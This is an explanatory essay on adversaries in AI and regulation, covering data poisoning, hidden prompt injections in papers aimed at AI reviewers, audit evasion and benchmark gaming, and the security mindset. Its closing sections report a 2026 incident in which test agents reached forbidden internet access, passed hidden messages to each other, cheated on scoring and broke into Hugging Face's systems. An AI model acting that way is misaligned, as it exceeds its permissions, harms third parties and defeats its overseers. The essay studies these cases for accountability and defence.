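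The US government has taken the American companies' side. In April 2026 the White House said it would share intelligence with them about distillation campaigns and help them develop defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, export controls still didn't cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026). A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad, which makes it harder to train any model, distilled or not.

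In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies suggest that AI companies subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers without telling them, though legitimate researchers should be told. An ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know.

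This amounts to advising AI companies to poison their rivals' training data, a tactic artists had been trying to use against AI companies for about three years.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Someone can imitate a living illustrator by training an image generator a little further on that illustrator's pictures. Glaze (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), a free program from the University of Chicago, is meant to prevent this. The program picks a very different style, such as Van Gogh's, and searches for small changes to the artist's picture that make a model's internal representation of it resemble that style, while limiting how noticeable the changes are to people. An imitator who trains on the altered pictures gets a model that has learned the wrong style.

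More than 1,000 artists took part in the researchers' surveys. Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% against the countermeasures the researchers tried.

Nightshade, from the same group, is more aggressive, because it is meant to damage the model for everyone who uses it. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2024) show how an artist can alter a picture of a dog so that a model in training treats it as a cat, while people still see a dog. A model may train on billions of images, but typically only thousands of them relate to any one subject, so the poisoned pictures have far fewer clean ones to outweigh than the total suggests. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to control what a version of Stable Diffusion drew for a chosen prompt, and the damage spread to related words.

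Artists have a serious disadvantage, however, because they have to publish first. Once somebody has copied a picture, the artist can't improve its protection, while the other side can spend years trying to remove it. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues found that simple methods, such as upscaling the pictures, were enough to get around Glaze and similar tools.

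In *LightShed* (Foerster and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a program on pairs of pictures, with and without protection, until it could recognise the alteration and remove it. The program detected Nightshade's alterations with 99.98% accuracy. The researchers presented this as a warning to artists and a reason to build better tools. The warning matters because an artist who posts more work online because they trust Glaze could end up worse off than one who had never heard of it.

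### Attacking in self-defence

In the scenario from Albert and colleagues, the protesters who hid from face recognition were attacking a system to defend themselves. Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues (2020) developed a similar idea in *POTs*, short for "protective optimization technologies". A company tunes its system to serve its own goals, and may ignore the harm to other people. Those people often aren't customers, so they can't complain or cancel their subscription. A POT lets them change what the system does from outside, by altering the inputs it depends on.

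One of their examples is a navigation app that sends drivers through a quiet town to save a few minutes. The drivers and the app's owner benefit, but the residents get the traffic. The researchers worked out how a town could change conditions on its own roads so that the app would stop recommending that route. The app's owner might see this as tampering with its data, but to the residents it is traffic management.

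This argument applies well to artists. They usually didn't agree to the training, and they can't take a picture back out of a finished model. They are altering their own work, and a developer who doesn't want poisoned pictures can avoid them by asking first. An artist who uses Nightshade is still the developer's adversary, because the artist is deliberately trying to make the model worse. But people who defend themselves are always their attacker's adversaries, so being an adversary doesn't in itself make an act wrong.

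The main objection to poisoning is that it also harms bystanders. A developer can choose not to take the pictures, but the person who later asks the model for a dog and gets a cat had no say in that choice. The harm also doesn't fall mainly on the biggest offenders, because a large company can afford software like LightShed to clean its data, while a university group or a hobbyist who downloads a public image collection may not know that it needs cleaning.

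This objection isn't very strong for pictures of dogs. The bystander loses a few seconds, and the artist may be trying to protect a living. Glaze harms others even less, because it mainly affects people trying to copy that artist. The objection gets much stronger when more depends on the model.

Poison Fountain, a project The Register reported on in January 2026, asks website owners to feed poisoned pages to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. The pages contain code with subtle errors. The organisers, some of whom reportedly work at large American AI companies, consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and want to damage it. The finding that 250 documents can poison a model encouraged them.

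If the organisers succeeded, a programmer at a hospital might get faulty code from an assistant and not notice. The artist's defence doesn't cover this, because the organisers aren't protecting work that someone took from them. They would say they are protecting everybody, but most of those people never agreed to bear the risk of faulty software. The organisers make a very similar complaint about AI companies. AI developers can also run and test code before training on it, so the project may do little damage to the companies that are best at testing.

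### Hidden instructions to reviewers

Scientists have defended prompt injection on similar grounds. Some researchers who review papers for conferences and journals now paste them into a chatbot and ask for a verdict. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding instructions to AI systems in 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The authors had hidden the instructions in white text or tiny type, and typically asked for only a positive review.

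One author, a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, defended this as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI even though many conferences forbid it. Another, at KAIST in South Korea, called it inappropriate and said they would withdraw the paper.

The organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the Waseda defence. They said hiding an instruction to get a favourable review was scientific misconduct, even though their reviewers weren't allowed to use AI to write reviews. They compared it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer shouldn't accept it. They did allow hidden instructions that only detect whether a reviewer has used AI.

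That distinction seems right. A request for praise lets the author benefit from a lazy reviewer instead of exposing one, at the expense of other authors who are competing for the same places and have done nothing wrong. Hidden text that tells the chatbot to include an unusual phrase in the review catches dishonest reviewers, goes unnoticed by honest ones, and doesn't make the paper more likely to be accepted.

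ICML itself used this second method in 2026. It hid instructions of that kind in the papers it sent out for review, then looked for the phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI. It rejected nearly 500 papers that reviewers whose reviews contained the phrases had submitted to the conference.

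## When is the developer the adversary?

ICML caught dishonest reviewers because the reviewers didn't know what it was checking for. Governments have a similar problem with companies, which often have to prove that a product is clean or safe before selling it but may earn more if it isn't. A company that cheats on the test is an adversary of the public that the test protects. The company is attacking the test, and it has an advantage most attackers lack, because it built the product and largely controls what the testers see.

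A defeat device detects a regulatory test and makes the product behave well only during the test. The dating apps that hid features from app-store reviewers used the same idea, but the best-known example involves cars.

### Volkswagen's cars on the road

US regulators used to test a car's emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the car drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could recognise this test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the official violation notice, which lists the clues the software used: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure.

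The software turned the emissions controls fully on when it detected a test and weakened them in normal driving. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, in normal driving.

The people who exposed this hoped to find clean cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to use diesels sold in the United States to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to CAFEE (2019), the centre at West Virginia University that did the testing. The budget was about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on the project. In spring 2013 the centre tested three cars in the laboratory, then drove them on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

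On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so it was hard to blame the roads or the equipment.

A smaller gap between road and laboratory emissions would have proved little. Carder said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a difference of three to four times wouldn't have surprised the team. According to ICCT (2017), light-duty diesels that had passed their laboratory tests averaged 2.3 times the emissions limit on the road across 11 major markets. That average presumably includes some cars with defeat devices, but much of the excess is probably due to laboratory tests being gentler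 than real driving.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) came out in May 2014. In September 2015, almost 16 months later, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to using a defeat device.

The EPA's first notice covered roughly 482,000 cars in the United States, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015), and Volkswagen put the worldwide number at about 11 million. In 2016 the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back or repairing the cars and compensating their owners. The next year it pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

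### Uber's inspectors

Uber's software recognised the people doing the testing, rather than the test itself as Volkswagen's did. Uber began offering rides in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without the city's permission, and inspectors tried to catch it by ordering rides. A program called Greyball looked for requests made near enforcement agencies and for credit cards that seemed to belong to government workers (Fortune, 2017). It showed the people it identified a false version of the app, with "ghost" cars that couldn't respond to them.

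The Register's *Portland posts full report on Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball* (2017) quotes the city's findings. Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to officials, and refused 29 of the inspectors' requests in two weeks.

Inspectors could tell in 2014 that Uber was avoiding them, but they didn't learn how until the *New York Times* described Uber's Greyball software in March 2017, according to Willamette Week's *Portland lauches investigation of Uber for evading regulators* (2017). Portland imposed no fine, as Consumerist's *Uber Also Used ‘Greyball’ Software To Evade City Transportation Officials* (2017) reported.

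Uber said it had created the program to prevent fraud and protect drivers. That may well be true, and this legitimate use makes such tools hard to ban. An inspector using a made-up account looks a lot like a fraudster doing the same, so software that is good at spotting fraudsters will often spot inspectors too.

### When nobody wrote the rule

Engineers at both companies had to write instructions for treating testers differently. An investigator who obtained the code could find those instructions and ask who had approved them. A learned model may contain no such instructions, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read like a program. The models poisoned with 250 documents behaved normally until a particular phrase appeared, though no line of code mentioned that phrase.

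A model can also behave differently in testing and in use by accident. Suppose a company trains a medical chatbot on questions written by doctors and rewards it for careful answers. The chatbot may learn to be careful when a question sounds like a doctor's, and less careful when a frightened parent types half a sentence. If the regulator's test questions also come from doctors, the chatbot will pass. Patients are then about as badly off as if the company had installed a defeat device, even though nobody intended the difference and perhaps nobody is aware of it.

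Researchers have shown that models can pass audits of their fairness or explanations while behaving differently in use, according to a review in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026).

An auditor who finds a difference still has to ask whether anyone intended it. A company that doesn't know about the difference isn't an adversary, because it hasn't acted deliberately. It becomes one if it finds out and keeps using the test result to reassure the regulator.

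### Fifty-nine covert checks

The road tests worked because the researchers drove the cars the way ordinary people do. An auditor can test a model in a similar way by sending queries that the company can't distinguish from its customers'.

Suppose a lender's system behaves properly in the official test but differently on 5% of ordinary applications. Each covert application then has a 95% chance of missing the problem. If the auditor sends 59 independent ones, the chance that they all miss it is

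0.95^59 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Rarer problems take far more work. If the system behaved differently on one application in a thousand, the auditor would need 2,995 checks to do as well.

The calculation fails if the company recognises some of the checks. If each check has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance that all 59 miss becomes (1 − 0.05q)^59. Godinot and colleagues use a formula of this form for a closely related problem. A lender escapes detection 22% of the time if it spots half the checks, and 55% of the time if it spots four in five.

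The checks also have to be independent and resemble real use. Testing 59 nearly identical applications is closer to repeating one check 59 times. If the 5% all come from rural applicants and the auditor invents only city addresses, adding more checks will not help.

The auditor must also be able to recognise the different behaviour. That was easy with exhaust gas, but a lender can refuse someone for many legitimate reasons, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. It helps to send the lender pairs of applications that differ in only one respect.

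The 5% is the chance that every check comes back clean if the lender is cheating at that rate. The chance that a lender with clean checks is cheating is a different number, because it also depends on how common such cheating was to begin with. Even after a clean result, the lender can change its system the next day.

### Audits that resist manipulation

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies how a regulator can measure a model's demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The regulator can send individual cases to the company's model and see its decisions. A random sample of cases gives a good estimate, but halving the error takes about four times as many cases.

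After the audit, the company can switch to any model that gives the same answers to the regulator's questions. Suppose a group has 200 possible applicants and the regulator asks about 100 of them. The company can keep those answers and change the other 100, which could move the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within a chosen error no matter which of these models the company switches to.

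To do this, the regulator needs questions whose answers limit how the lender could answer other questions. Suppose a lender approves everyone above a certain income and no one below it. If it accepts someone on $30,001 but refuses someone on $29,999, those two answers settle nearly every other case. But the regulator has to know that the lender uses that kind of rule. Yan and Zhang worked out the best way to choose questions, found that it takes too much computation to use, and designed a practical method that needs only slightly more questions.

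Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) show in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, an auditor can't use one answer to predict another, and no strategy beats random sampling. Many modern models come close to being this flexible, so they argue that regulators need more access than the right to ask questions.

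Both studies assume that the company answers the auditor with its real model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) drops that assumption. It points out that regulators currently have to announce audits, which gives a company time to prepare special answers. If the company also knows which answers the auditor would consider plausible, it can always find some that look both fair and honest. Auditors do better with a private collection of cases whose correct answers they know, because a company that changes its answers to look fair will get some of those cases wrong. This limits how much unfairness the company can hide without getting caught.

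In an audit of 400 cases split evenly between two groups, a company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing only two answers, according to Godinot and colleagues. Their 2026 protocol requires the company to commit to answers for a much larger set of cases. The auditor then looks up some of those answers using a cryptographic method that hides which ones were chosen. Because the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will see, it has to change answers across the whole set to hide the unfairness.

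In one test on data about criminal defendants, a company trying to hide half of the racial gap had to change 156 answers instead of 39. If the auditor had independently obtained the real answers for 50 cases, the calculated chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. On hate-speech data in which the smaller group made up only 8% of cases, that chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. The method may therefore help small minorities least, and it still depends on some honest answers from outside the audit.

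Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access to a model, since someone who can query it enough times may be able to copy it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) tries to reduce that risk. Its auditor submits sets of people, one from each group, and never sees the model's decision about an individual.

### Records and insiders

Queries can reveal what a system does, but an auditor usually needs records to find out why it does it and who knew. Useful records include training data, internal test results, logs and messages between staff. Fortune (2017) reported in May that Portland planned to subpoena Uber to get access to Greyball.

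Companies may delay handing over records or hand over faulty ones. Godinot and colleagues list cases of both, along with a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. Outsiders have little way to tell whether such a change is an attempt to influence the study or ordinary business.

Insiders can often expose what a developer hides. The *New York Times* learned about Uber's Greyball program from current and former employees. Like the saboteurs discussed earlier, whistleblowers use their access against their employer's wishes, so the employer may well see them as adversaries, though the public has good reason to see them as allies.

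### Meta and the regulators' searches

A more recent case also comes from leaked records. In 2024, Japanese regulators who were worried about scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram searched for them in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of adverts on the company's platforms. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters used internal documents to investigate how Meta responded, and Carrier Management (2025) republished the investigation.

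Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan were using to find scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted adverts that looked fraudulent. They wrote that they wanted to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within months, they went four days without finding any fraudulent adverts. A senior legislator remarked on the improvement, and Japan didn't impose the rule. Meta added the tactic to a "playbook" for other countries.

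Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam adverts was not misleading. Meta had removed them from its platforms as well as the library, he said, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. He added that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone is right that each deletion protected people, but that doesn't answer the main complaint. Suppose Meta carries 10,000 scam adverts and the regulators' searches find 200. Deleting those 200 removes every scam advert the regulators can see but only 2% of the total. The regulators were using their search results as a sample, which works only if Meta treats the adverts in it like all the others. The fall in users' reports supports Meta's case better, because users don't find adverts by searching the library, though the figure comes from Meta itself.

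If the documents are accurate, the tactic worked only while the regulators didn't know about it, since they could have switched to other search terms. So Meta was acting as the regulators' adversary, even though it was also deleting scams.

According to the same documents, when Taiwan made Meta verify advertisers, Meta's software showed the blocked adverts more often to people in other countries. Nobody may have planned this, as it could simply result from software choosing the most profitable audience it is allowed to reach. But Meta's staff noticed, and one document said that the harm would move along with the revenue. A regulator that counted scams only in Taiwan would have missed the increase elsewhere.

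### The best of 27

AI developers also submit their models to tests that no regulator requires. Chatbot Arena ranks models publicly by having people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

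Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality. If 27 equally good versions got scores that varied by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect and found that picking the best of 20 versions raised the score by about 100 points.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulation rested on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes.

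Both sides have something at stake. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the ranking, and LMArena's reputation depends on people trusting its scores. LMArena is probably right that the boost from luck is small, because new votes correct it. But Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that an earlier reply had skipped the most interesting point. If developers can submit dozens of models and hide the poor results, they have an incentive to game the system, and readers lose useful information about how well those developers are doing.

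A related complaint is more serious. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place differed slightly from the one Meta released and was "optimized for conversationality". Meta's announcement called the tested version experimental, but someone who saw only the ranking could easily have assumed it was the model they could download.

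### Evasion, gaming or poor measurement?

Evading a check means showing the checker something different from what everyone else gets, which is broader than the technical sense of evasion used earlier. Volkswagen and Uber clearly did this. Gaming means improving the measured result much more than the thing it is supposed to measure, usually within the rules. Poor measurement gives a wrong impression even if nobody exploits it.

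Private testing on Chatbot Arena was gaming, since the operator allowed it. The Maverick episode was closer to evasion, because the tested product wasn't the released one, but Meta's disclosure makes it much less serious than Volkswagen's deception. Meta's searches are the hardest to classify. The documents describe an attempt to control what regulators would find, but regulators saw the same library as everyone else, unlike in the Greyball case. The searches were therefore gaming, but gaming intended to mislead can do as much damage in practice as evasion.

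Covert checks and penalties are suitable remedies for evasion. For gaming, changing the rules often makes more sense. Singh and colleagues, for example, recommend publishing every result and limiting private versions to perhaps three at a time. Poor measurement calls for a better test, which also makes evasion easier to notice. Regulators would have noticed Volkswagen's cars sooner if they had already been measuring emissions on the road.

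### What companies owe regulators

The EU AI Act requires companies to be truthful about their systems and to plan for foreseeable misuse by other people. Under Article 99, a company that gives national authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for intentionally or negligently misleading it or refusing to let it evaluate a model. It has had this power since 2 August 2026. It can also request access to source code, which partly provides what Godinot and colleagues wanted in 2024.

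The lower limit in Article 99 creates an odd incentive to lie, because breaking the Act's main duties on high-risk systems can bring a fine of 3%. Suppose a company would pay the full 3% if it admitted a violation, and 4% in total if the authorities caught it lying. Lying would then carry a lower expected fine whenever the chance of getting caught was below 75%. Real fines depend on the circumstances, including how far the company cooperated, and Volkswagen's losses went well beyond fines, but the example shows why the auditor's chance of detecting a lie matters so much.

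California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and must not mislead anyone about whether they are following it. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for these larger developers.

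SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires the larger developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovered a rigged test might not qualify. The law deals with catastrophes, so a biased lending model or mass scam adverts would normally fall outside it.

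Both sets of penalties are new, and the clearest enforcement so far has come under other laws. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because it failed to give researchers access to public data and because its advert library had faults.

In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam adverts. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office) alleges that Meta told consumers and regulators it had robust tools for removing scams, while refusing to use some that would have worked. The state is suing under its ordinary law against deceptive trade practices. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million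 scam adverts.

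## How does a safety mindset model a hostile adversary?

The laboratory test that Volkswagen cheated on was a reasonable way to measure an honest company's cars but a poor way to catch a cheat. Its designers could have noticed this by asking how they would beat it themselves. Computer security specialists call the habit of asking such questions the security mindset.

### Painting someone else's valuables

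In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier illustrates this mindset with SmartWater, a liquid that carries a unique identifier linked to its owner. Owners paint it on their valuables to prove that the items are theirs. When Schneier first heard about it, he thought it would be better to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

The liquid works in both cases. It shows who bought the liquid, and the police have to infer who owns the television. That inference is safe only if people never paint things that belong to someone else. An engineer might spend months checking that the liquid survives washing without writing that assumption down.

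In another of Schneier's everyday examples, a student picked up her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name. Most customers would be pleased that it was so quick, but she wondered what would stop a stranger from taking a car the same way.

Good engineers do always think about failure, as several readers pointed out in the comments, but the causes of failure they plan for, such as storms, mostly don't adapt to the plan or target a bridge's weakest bolt. Another reader asked how the security mindset differs from a criminal's. Schneier replied that the two are deeply similar, and that the difference is whether someone uses a weakness to make things safer or for personal gain, a distinction red teams also depend on.

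### Don't imagine the opponent giving up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, adapted the idea for people designing AI systems that may become smarter than their designers. Much of the advice in his *AI safety mindset* (2017) applies to any opponent.

Yudkowsky starts with programmers who invent their own ciphers. The programmer looks at the encrypted message, sees what looks like random data, and imagines the opponent seeing the same thing and giving up. A real opponent wants to read the message and keeps working on it. Yudkowsky suggests that designers imagine they are the ones locked out and refuse to lose.

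He also advises designers to assume that their next scheme doesn't work. Competent engineers who set out to design a good bridge usually succeed, but most new ciphers are insecure. The designer should first ask how the scheme breaks and then let other people attack it, because anyone can invent a cipher that they can't break themselves. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of which had looked excellent in their inventors' own tests.

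Designers may avoid looking for flaws without realising it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing what it observes would do science and create art. Scientific laws do summarise many observations, but the AI could earn far more reward by setting up a device that sends it encrypted strings of zeros, which look random, and then reveals the key. The AI could then compress the whole stream to almost nothing. Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber stopped looking for other ways to earn the reward once he had found activities he valued.

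The last piece of advice is to treat harmless failures as warnings. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Ed Felten on companies that sent customers email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. They presumably thought replies would vanish harmlessly. Then someone registered the domain and began receiving them, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Using an address they controlled would have been easier and safer for the companies than trying to predict what might end up at donotreply.com.

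Because fixing every odd fault is expensive, Yudkowsky accepts that the maker of a word processor might reasonably wait for a customer to complain. He wants every such fault fixed in things like space probes and nuclear reactors, where waiting to learn from the first failure is unacceptable.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

The difference between ordinary testing and the security mindset can be written as two formulas. Suppose a developer has a model f, some inputs x and the right answers y. A loss L measures how wrong each answer is, and might be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Ordinary reliability is the average loss over inputs that turn up naturally:

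E[L(f(x), y)]

where E stands for the average. An adversary can change the input first. If D is the set of changes available, the adversary picks the change d that does the most damage, so the developer needs to know

E[max over d in D of L(f(x + d), y)]

Suppose a spammer can disguise each message in 200 ways, and the filter catches 198 of them. A spammer who picks a disguise at random gets through 1% of the time, so the filter's average loss is 1%. A spammer who picks one of the two the filter misses gets through every time, so its worst-case loss is 100%. The filter in the 2004 experiment showed a similar gap once the simulated spammer could add words.

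The result depends heavily on D. If a developer allows for added words but not for text inside a picture, the second formula gives a reassuring result that doesn't apply to a spammer who puts text in pictures.

Developers usually can't calculate the worst case, because there are too many possible changes to try. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed attack proves much less, since a better one may exist. Yudkowsky makes this point by comparing a bridge builder, who has to find one design that stands up, with a security engineer, who has to find one that survives every attack an opponent could think of. The second task is harder, and it is also harder to know that you have succeeded.

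### Hundreds of tries, or seven

An adversary who doesn't know the best attack can keep trying. If a filter fails on 1% of tries and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is

1 − 0.99^n

which is 63% for 100 tries and 99% for 459. The same arithmetic helped the auditor who sent covert applications to a lender, but here it helps the attacker.

An adaptive adversary needs fewer tries. Suppose a message has 100 possible disguises and only one works. A spammer who picks at random each time and forgets earlier failures needs 100 tries on average. One who crosses off the failures needs about 50. If each response also reveals which half of the remaining disguises contains the one that works, seven responses are enough to find it.

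Real systems can leak information by accident. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that checks guesses at a secret password and answers only "Yep" or "Nope". Its builder has proved mathematically that it never gives any other answer, and has put it in a fortress. But the program compares the guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. An attacker who measures the delay can work out the password one character at a time.

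For a password of 20 lower-case letters, using response times to guess one letter at a time reduces the search from about 2 × 10^28 possible passwords to at most 520 guesses. In practice the attacker would have to repeat each guess many times, because other delays blur the measurement. The builder had spent a fortune on parts of the machine that nobody needed to attack, which Yudkowsky compares to building a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert.

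### Does an adversary need malice?

The second formula includes a maximum but no reason for seeking it. A spammer looks for it to make money, while a computer program may find it just by searching for whatever gets the highest score.

Yudkowsky says that an AI shouldn't be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls this a large "if". His example is AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an AI that maximises a numerical reward. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would train it by controlling the reward. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the reward signal. Yudkowsky doesn't consider this a malfunction, because the design specifies maximising that signal.

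The danger grows with the strength of the search, even without any hostile intent. Suppose a program can choose among 1,000 strategies. The legitimate ones score up to 90 points, and one that exploits a bug in the scoring gets 100. A program that tries ten strategies at random finds the exploit 1% of the time. A program that tries all 1,000 always chooses the exploit, because it has the highest score.

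Selection can produce surprises like this without any planning. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected populations of flour beetles for low numbers of adults. Some populations produced fewer young, as someone hoping for restraint might have expected, but others developed more slowly, and in some the beetles ate more of each other's eggs and larvae.

Not everyone thinks these examples justify a security mindset in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope argues that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security. He considers raising children an important comparison for training a model, and people do that without a security mindset. A finished model may face hostile users, but the training process doesn't face adversaries to the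 same extent.

This objection is strongest as a claim about what training is. The procedure that adjusts a model's parameters has no representation of the developers' plan, so it can't look for ways around it. A badly trained model might, but the developers would have created that adversary themselves, and they would do better to avoid creating it than to prepare defenses against it.

Yudkowsky agrees with much of that last point. He thinks the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, and he doubts that people could contain a hostile system much smarter than themselves. But developers may build a hostile system without knowing it, so they need to check for one before they have evidence that it exists. A safeguard may also work only because the current model isn't capable enough to see through it, and it could then fail on a more capable one.

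Pope is right that training isn't an attack, and treating every odd result as hostile would waste a lot of effort. But the argument for looking at the worst case depends on how hard the system searches and how many bad strategies score well, not on hostility. A child paid to tidy a bedroom may push everything under the bed, and a parent can find out by looking. Checking gets much harder if the child is better at hiding things than the parent is at finding them.

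### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, which asks AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in programs. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure the most they could do, and had cut off their direct access to the internet. Some of the agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose models were responsible. It described an autonomous AI attacker and said that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attacker's logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*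 (Forlini, 2026) reports that these were Anthropic's models. Hugging Face had to switch to a Chinese model that it could run itself.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Both companies first thought that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, explains that most of the agents already had the right answers through cheating, but believed that the test would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so continuing the attack didn't raise their scores.

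The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI supplied the records and agreed to the scope of the investigation, but didn't pay for it.

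The incident fits Yudkowsky's advice well. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving each other messages since May. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, along with forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what it meant. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate.

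The agents also kept trying. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions. Most failed, but Forlini reports that together they opened a way in. The attempts were far from independent, because the agents shared what they had learned. The test gave them a reason to persist. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

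The incident gives some support to both sides of the argument about malice. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. The training procedure had no intention of harming Hugging Face, which is what Pope would expect, but it rewarded habits that are useful to an attacker. However, OpenAI had asked the models to attack software and had removed safeguards. In later tests, a model given the same setup and instructions as ChatGPT could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The incident is therefore better evidence of what these models could do than of how often they would do it for an ordinary customer.

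### Who was the adversary?

The four questions from the start need a protected party, and the obvious one is Hugging Face.

| | Aims opposed to Hugging Face's? | Deliberate? | Adapted? | Permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that joined the attack | Yes | Yes, in that they chose their targets and methods | Yes | To attack the test's programs, but not Hugging Face |
| Staff who ran the test | No | They intended the test but not the intrusion | No | From OpenAI only |
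| OpenAI as a company | No | No sign of it | No | None from Hugging Face |

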